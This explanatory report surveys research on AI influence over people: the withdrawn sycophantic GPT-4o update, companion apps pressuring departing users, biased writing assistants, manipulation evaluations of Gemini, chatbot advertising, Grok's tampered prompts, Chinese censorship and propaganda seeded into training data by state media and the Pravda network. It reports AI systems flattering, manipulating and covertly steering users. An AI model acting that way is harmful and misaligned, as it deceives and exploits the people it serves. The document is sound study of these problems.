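Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the developer weights quality and approval equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes the model more flattering even though nobody asked for that.

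On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the changes together seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

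OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, and says that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, since people tend to like being flattered.

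### Flattering advice

The update stood out because its flattery was blatant, but milder sycophancy was already common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The GPT-4o version tested was from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so newer models may behave differently.

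In an experiment to measure the effect on users, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that approved of what they had done, and half to one that disapproved. On a 7-point scale, people who got approval rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who got disapproval, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers higher and said they were more likely to use the chatbot again.

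Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and the other group described theirs that way about as often. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a flattering reply came from a person and others that it came from AI. People trusted the AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

This is good evidence that an AI's verdict affects how people judge their own behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from flattery. The disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified, and no group got a balanced answer. If disapproval lowered people's opinion of themselves as much as approval raised it, flattery alone added only about half a point. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

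### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner. Many make money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer and keep coming back. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. They used GPT-4o to play the user, held 200 short conversations on each app, and ended each one with a goodbye.

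Five of the apps answered an average of 37% of goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint about something the user would miss by leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

The audit doesn't show whether the companies planned these replies. Users create many of the characters on apps such as Character.ai, and a model trained on human dialogue could have learned from it that lonely characters beg people to stay. Either way, a company that profits from longer conversations has little reason to remove such replies, though Flourish's result suggests it could do so.

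To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They then asked another 1,137 people to imagine getting the same kinds of reply and rate how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
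| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The reply that hinted at something more to say kept people longest and did not make them more eager to quit. When asked, people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, so they could recognise the tactic, but they didn't seem to resent it. Curiosity explained much of its effect and enjoyment explained none. Of the people who answered any of the five manipulative replies, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only to be polite.

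An extra 82 seconds is a small harm, and the app can cause it only when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, although more than half of the longest ones did. De Freitas and colleagues also measured only a single goodbye to an unfamiliar chatbot. The tactic worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, but guilt might have a stronger effect on someone who has been attached to a chatbot for a year.

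The more serious allegations about companion apps concern vulnerable users. The company behind Character.ai announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Those cases are not evidence about goodbyes, and experiments can't ethically test such harms. The bankruptcy also put users' private conversations up for sale. The company announced in December that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform at auction. If a court approves the sale, the buyer will also get user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

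### Writing assistants

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people draft or refine text with AI. If the AI's suggestions favor one view, people may write things they otherwise wouldn't have, and then come to believe them.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's side. Their answers to a later survey also moved towards that side.

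*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a 5-point scale than people who wrote alone. That equals about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, similar to the effect of an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the result. Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted.

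In the other experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with an AI assistant again moved towards its position, while those of people without one did not. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them afterwards, didn't reduce the shift, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

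These are the clearest results on influence that people fail to notice. The researchers don't know why opinions shift. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or they may remember the assistant's arguments best. The researchers also didn't test whether the shift lasts.

The experiments probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because every participant had to write an essay on the exact subject of the bias, and most everyday writing, such as email, isn't about subjects like fracking. When Velez and colleagues slipped political arguments into ordinary chatbot conversations for eight weeks, opinions hardly changed. A biased assistant is likely to have the most influence on people who are already writing about the issue, such as students, journalists and legislators' staff.

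### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether it changes people's minds, since either can happen without the other. It reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements.

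Two groups talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose a riskier fund. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. For the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A third group read cards that also favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing people's minds on policy, and both were more successful than the cards. On investments, the manipulative version was better than the other at strengthening opinions people already held, but no better at reversing them. On health, the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the other version, which was sometimes less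 effective than the cards.

The choice of tactic may explain part of this. Users were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other people or made users doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

A company that counts manipulative replies before releasing a model therefore learns how often the model tries to manipulate people, but not how much harm it will do. The 8.8% figure also doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use, because even that version had a hidden goal. It is more relevant to businesses that give a chatbot a sales target without mentioning manipulation.

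### Advertising and sales

Chatbot advertising could give a model such a target. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults with a free account or the cheapest subscription. When it announced the plan in January, OpenAI said it would label the advertisements, place them below the answers and keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also said that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it doesn't aim to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT.

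Users can see that an advertisement is labeled, but they can't easily check whether it has changed the answer above it. An outside researcher could test this by asking the same shopping questions many times with and without advertisements, and counting how often the answers mention the advertisers' products.

Labels matter because people are bad at spotting advertisements inside an answer. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave some of their 179 participants a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. The sample was small, and the study tested a practice that OpenAI says it avoids.

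Getting people to spend money is harder than changing what they say they prefer. Akbulut and colleagues let participants give up part of a bonus payment to buy a trial of a supplement, donate to a campaign or invest in the strategy they had chosen. Compared with the cards, talking to the AI made people more likely to invest, but had no clear effect on donations or supplement purchases. The products and charities were invented, and the cards used for comparison were themselves one-sided, so the results might differ in a real shop.

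### The case that this is ordinary and mostly harmless

Much of this influence comes with help that people want. Someone who has had a terrible day may prefer encouragement to a balanced assessment, and an assistant that tailors its suggestions to its user's taste can save an hour of shopping. De Freitas and colleagues themselves cite evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness. Human friends also say "leaving already?", and few people would want to make that illegal.

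Ordinary advertising also has less power than its critics often assume. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied 288 brands of consumer goods in the US in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*. Their estimate for the median brand implies that doubling television advertising would raise sales by only about 1%.

The comparison with television is reassuring about labelled advertisements, but less so about recommendations. A television viewer knows who paid for an advertisement and soon sees a competitor's. A person who asks a chatbot which mattress to buy may get one answer and believe it is impartial. People also want the influence in some cases more than in others. Users of the flattering chatbot preferred it, but partly because they took its praise for an honest opinion. Most people who kept talking to the companion after saying goodbye repeated that they wanted to go.

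### What the law requires someone to prove

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Laws specifically about companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | National regulators, to whom anyone can complain | Manipulation that distorted people's decisions and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm |
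| California's SB 243 | A person who suffered an injury | The company broke one of the law's specific duties, and this caused the injury |
| New York's companion law | The state attorney general | The company lacked the required safety procedure or reminders |

The EU bans AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban, with the same threshold for harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

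A company can break the manipulation ban without intending to distort anyone's behaviour if its system has that effect. But the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue about whether the ban covers a tactic that a model picked up in training. The threshold for harm is a bigger obstacle to applying the ban. Keeping someone with an AI companion for an extra 82 seconds would hardly meet it, nor would shifting someone's view of fracking by half a point. The ban targets serious harm to people, so it may miss a small influence on millions of them.

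The American laws avoid the difficulty of proving manipulation by requiring specific precautions. New York and California both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and at least every three hours the company must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. An injured Californian can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Compliance with these rules is much easier to check than a person's state of mind, but a company can follow all of them and still have its companion plead with adults not to end a conversation.

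The hardest thing to prove under the EU's rules is what a person would have decided without the manipulation. A single conversation can't show this, but companies can estimate it across many users because they already give randomly chosen groups different versions of a product and compare what they do, as OpenAI did before releasing its flattering update. A regulator with access to those tests could see whether a new version made people stay longer or spend more, but an individual user has no such records.

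## Who decides what AI systems say about politics and news?

The company that runs a chatbot has the most control over its political answers. But governments can give the company orders, and outsiders can publish text for the model to learn from or find in a web search. Researchers have documented influence by all three. They know less about how much this influence changes what people believe, and the best evidence comes from experiments with social media feeds.

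### Where an answer can change

| Stage | What someone can change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text the model learns from | The developer, and anyone who publishes or withholds a lot of text |
| Post-training | The answers that training rewards | The developer, and governments that regulate it |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions that come before every conversation | The company running the chatbot |
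| Web search | The pages the model reads before it answers | The search company, and anyone whose pages rank highly |
| Filter | The questions and answers that a separate program blocks | The company running the chatbot, and governments that regulate it |

A company can change a system prompt, or undo the change, in minutes. Changing what a model learned in training takes far longer, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data.

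### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on Musk's social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. When a user asked why, it replied that xAI had instructed it to, Space Daily reported. That reply is poor evidence because chatbots can make up their instructions, but xAI confirmed that somebody had changed the system prompt without permission and got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. Musk had previously accused South African leaders of pushing for such a genocide, but nothing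 xAI published shows whether he was involved in the change.

According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update in July accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, and Grok praised Hitler. That month xAI also found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, searched for statements by Musk or the company to align its answers with them. xAI explained, in a statement quoted in Willison (2025), that the model had no opinion of its own to give but could identify xAI as its maker. An owner's views can therefore reach users without any instruction from the owner.

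Musk also found that instructions have limits. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes a post in which Musk described spending hours on the system prompt and blamed "garbage" in the underlying model. People noticed these incidents quickly because the replies were extreme. A prompt that made Grok slightly more favorable to one party would have been much harder to notice.

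### China's rules for chatbots

Since 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and banned output that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must register AI services with the government before releasing them to the public, and they had registered 611 by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

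In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

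The country where the developer was based made much more difference than the language of the question, and the gap between Chinese and other models shrank on less sensitive subjects. These findings count against the possibility that the models learned to refuse from censored Chinese text, without any order to the companies. Pan and Xu caution that such a comparison can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, though that explanation fits best.

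When a model refuses to answer, users at least know to look elsewhere. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used politically sensitive photographs and questions to test nine models that can interpret images. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while answers that advanced the government's account became more common. Anyone who counted only refusals would have concluded that Qwen was becoming less censored. An answer advancing the government's account might call detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers", and asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of getting such an answer. All nine models were small, and the Qwen generations also differed in size and design, so the cause of the shift is unclear.

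Other Chinese models still refuse often. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims, but with only 18% of those involving criticisms of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 such requests with a filter before the model could answer.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the developer's filter, but it may not avoid the rest of the censorship. According to *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon did not show the original's unusual answers on China, but Yang and colleagues cite a study that located R1's censorship in its weights, which anyone who downloads the model also gets. Further training can remove it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models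 can be undone, new research shows* that the American company CTGT trained a new model on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers, and the new model did not inherit the censorship. CTGT sells custom models and tested only one pair, so its result does not show that the censorship usually disappears. People in China have fewer ways around the rules because their government blocks ChatGPT.

### State media in training data

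A government can also influence models made by companies it doesn't regulate, because those companies train on text from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a large open collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found long matching passages in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

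To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave a small open-weight model, Llama 2, extra training on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction. They also tested commercial models, and human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The cross-country pattern is only a correlation, and the Llama 2 experiment added the articles at the end of training, when they may have more influence than they would among trillions of other words. Still, together the results make it likely that censorship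 in one country affects chatbots built in another.

So much text is available in English that state media supplied only 0.19% of the pages in an English training collection in 2025, according to Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. But the share of those state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the rise reflects changes in which outlets are classified as controlled, since the 2022 classification gives 82% for 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages, while controlled outlets mostly didn't. State media matter much more in languages with little text online, such as Uyghur, where they supply 17.8% of the pages.

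### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English sites had only about 955 visitors a month. This suggests its operators publish for search engines and AI models instead of people.

In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the Moscow-based Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of 450 answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots supported such claims, and 8% linked to a Pravda site.

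Much of the difference comes from the prompts. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim 10% of the time when asked neutrally, 30% when the question assumes the claim is true, and 60% when the user is trying to produce misinformation. The average is 33%, but a person who asks neutrally whether the claim is true has a 10% chance of being given the false claim. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious.

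Alyukov and colleagues mixed five of NewsGuard's prompts with three about widely debunked claims and five about obscure stories. Nearly all the links to Pravda came in answers to the narrow prompts. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite the network when no reliable outlet has covered a subject, which is known as a data void. This explanation doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, because publishing millions of articles is a good way to fill such gaps. The low figure is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers got their 416 answers by repeating only 13 prompts, and developers may have fixed some of the failures after NewsGuard's report.

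Later studies support the idea that the wording of a question matters. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) counted any source linked to the Russian state and found them in 11% of answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine and 24% of answers to malicious ones. Only two links in the study led to Pravda. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a study in which the think tank Demos tested how models responded to lurid claims from a fake Russian human rights group. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as part of a legitimate debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected them in 52%. Some of the models were old or available only to developers.

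The most useful comparison for chatbots is ordinary search, which many people would otherwise use. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did.

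Propaganda is harder to remove from training data than from search results, where companies can block a site they know to be unreliable. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, held 37 English Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny part of an archive that collects some two billion pages a month, and archived pages don't always end up in a model's training data. DFRLab got Meta's Llama 3.1 to reproduce an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Developers can also filter out propaganda before training, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers did this with Russian propaganda.

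### Political slant and official neutrality

American users also see a slant in Western models. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to political questions. On average, the raters saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. These ratings measure how answers look to readers, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it.

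In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic instead tested whether models helped equally well with matching requests from opposite political sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main grader. Grok's high score shows that a good average doesn't rule out an owner's influence on particular subjects.

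Governments have begun to demand that AI systems be neutral, so someone has to define neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. It covers only what the government buys, but a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions might change the one everybody uses. The order is much weaker than China's rules, because a company can refuse the contract and keep selling to the public.

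### Who pays for the news?

AI answers depend on journalism but can reduce news organisations' income. The Pew Research Center tracked the Google searches of 900 Americans in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits.

Only 18% of the searches produced a summary. If summaries caused the whole difference, clicks on ordinary results fell by about 8% overall:

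1 − (0.82 × 15 + 0.18 × 8) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.08

If every search had a summary, clicks would fall by nearly half. The true effect may be smaller, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle, and people might have clicked less after those searches anyway.

Readers who don't click through to the source may also get a worse account of the news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The journalists work for organisations that compete with these products, and the study didn't check how many errors people make when they read the news themselves.

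Some publishers have sold AI companies access to their work. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. A local newspaper has far less to bargain with. It can block AI companies' programs from copying its pages, but if many independent outlets do so, models learn from whatever remains free. Li and colleagues found that, among state media, the free English-language material comes mostly from outlets under government control.

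### Experiments on social media feeds

The owners of social networks have long controlled which posts people see first, so researchers have been able to test the effects of that control. In a collaboration with Meta, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). They used the platforms less and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of their 23,000 participants and also found no measurable effect on attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

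An experiment on X had a different result. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed made people's opinions more conservative on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump, but didn't significantly change which party they supported. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, probably because people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had shown them.

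This asymmetry may explain part of Meta's result too. Most participants had used ranked feeds for years, and turning off the ranking for three months couldn't undo what they had already learned or whom they followed. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its ordinary feed might have had a different effect.

The size of the effect depends on what the ranking changes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to show X users more or fewer hostile political posts for ten days. This changed their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. An owner can therefore shift some opinions slightly across millions of people, but the experiments don't support the idea that an owner can choose what users believe.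 They also don't show that Musk ordered X's ranking to favour conservatives, since an algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most reactions could have the same effect without such an order.

### What limits this power?

Users who distrust one chatbot can ask another. This works well when one company has changed its system prompt, since rival chatbots don't share it, but less well when the training data contains state media, since many developers collect the same web pages. Asking the same question in another language can help more. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

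People also find a chatbot less persuasive when they think it is biased, but fluent answers that follow a government's account give them little reason to suspect bias. Leaks could reveal a secret instruction, and xAI now publishes Grok's system prompts, but a published prompt doesn't show which answers the company rewarded in post-training.

Independent audits can detect a slant that no single user would notice, because auditors can compare thousands of answers across companies, languages and dates. Companies respond to audits. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its search summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions. This fixed the tested examples but didn't show that Bing would handle new false stories any better, so auditors have to keep writing new questions.

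## Has AI-made misinformation changed elections or beliefs?

A false story can change an election only if somebody produces it, voters see it, some of them believe it, and the belief affects whether or how they vote. AI has made producing false stories much cheaper. The evidence is progressively weaker for each later step, and researchers have rarely measured an effect on votes.

### Production and attention

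Music streaming shows that AI can produce a lot of content that gets little attention. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the streaming service received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. AI tracks drew only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. If that is still true, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

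The comparison understates the popularity of AI music a little, because uploads are new music while streams include everything in the catalogue. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and these numbered more than 42 million by October, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The audience for AI music is therefore small partly because the company that controls distribution limits it. A social network that promotes whatever gets the most reactions might give AI-made material a much larger audience.

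People may also not know when they have encountered AI-generated content. According to Deezer (2026), 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, but 57% have some. If both figures describe the same people, at least 31% are mistaken.

### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio clip went viral in which the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost to Robert Fico's by about five percentage points. To produce that gap by itself, the clip would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters from Progressive Slovakia to Fico's party. Nobody knows how many voters heard the clip and believed it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite researchers who think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling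 explain both why the clip spread and why Fico won.

In January 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, though a jury later acquitted the consultant. Whether someone voted is public record in the United States, so a researcher with the list of phone numbers could compare turnout among the people called with turnout among similar people who weren't. Without such a comparison, we know only that the call kept at most 20,000 people from voting.

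Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly came first with about 23% of the vote. The court's reasons included undisclosed use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. But the declassified Romanian intelligence documents mainly described paid influencers and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote. Such accounts can promote ordinary videos without any AI-made content, so the case is better evidence about hidden campaigning on social media than about AI. Georgescu's videos had a large audience on TikTok, but the documents didn't show how many votes they won him.

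### The 2026 US midterms

Campaigns used AI much more in the US midterms of November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies a 2024 total of about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. By early October, Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had counted an average of about $470,000 of spending per ad. AI may have made the ads cheap to produce, but campaigns still had to pay to show them.

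An AI-generated ad isn't necessarily misinformation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. However, many of the ads Ridout and Franz tracked did not disclose that AI had made them.

Republicans lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that the Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), won the Senate race in Texas. These results suggest that AI ads can't overcome everything else in an election, but they don't show that the ads had no effect, since Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. A campaign could measure the effect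 by showing an ad in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes there with those elsewhere.

### The case that the fears were overblown

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines every case in a database of AI use in 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. In another, journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

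For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. A voice impersonator could have recorded the fake Biden call, for example. People also made many "cheap fakes" with ordinary editing, such as a video of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi with the word "not" cut from a sentence. In the US, one project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made ones.

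This argument works well for a single famous fake, but less well for operations that need a lot of material. Making 10,000 different fakes would cost $3 million at $300 each, but only $10,000 at $1 each. A government could afford either amount, but a small group could afford only the $10,000.

Simon and Altay collected counts from several places, mostly for 2024 elections. The counts suggest that AI produced only a small share of the misinformation.

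| Place | What researchers or companies counted | AI-made content |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI-made disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
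| EU and French elections | Viral AI-made disinformation or deepfakes | 11 cases |

Simon and Altay argue that more or better misinformation would change little, because its influence was never limited by a lack of supply. People have limited attention, rely on a few sources they trust, and mostly look for claims that fit what they already think. Someone who wants to believe that an election was stolen can already find hundreds of posts supporting that belief, so adding more makes little difference.

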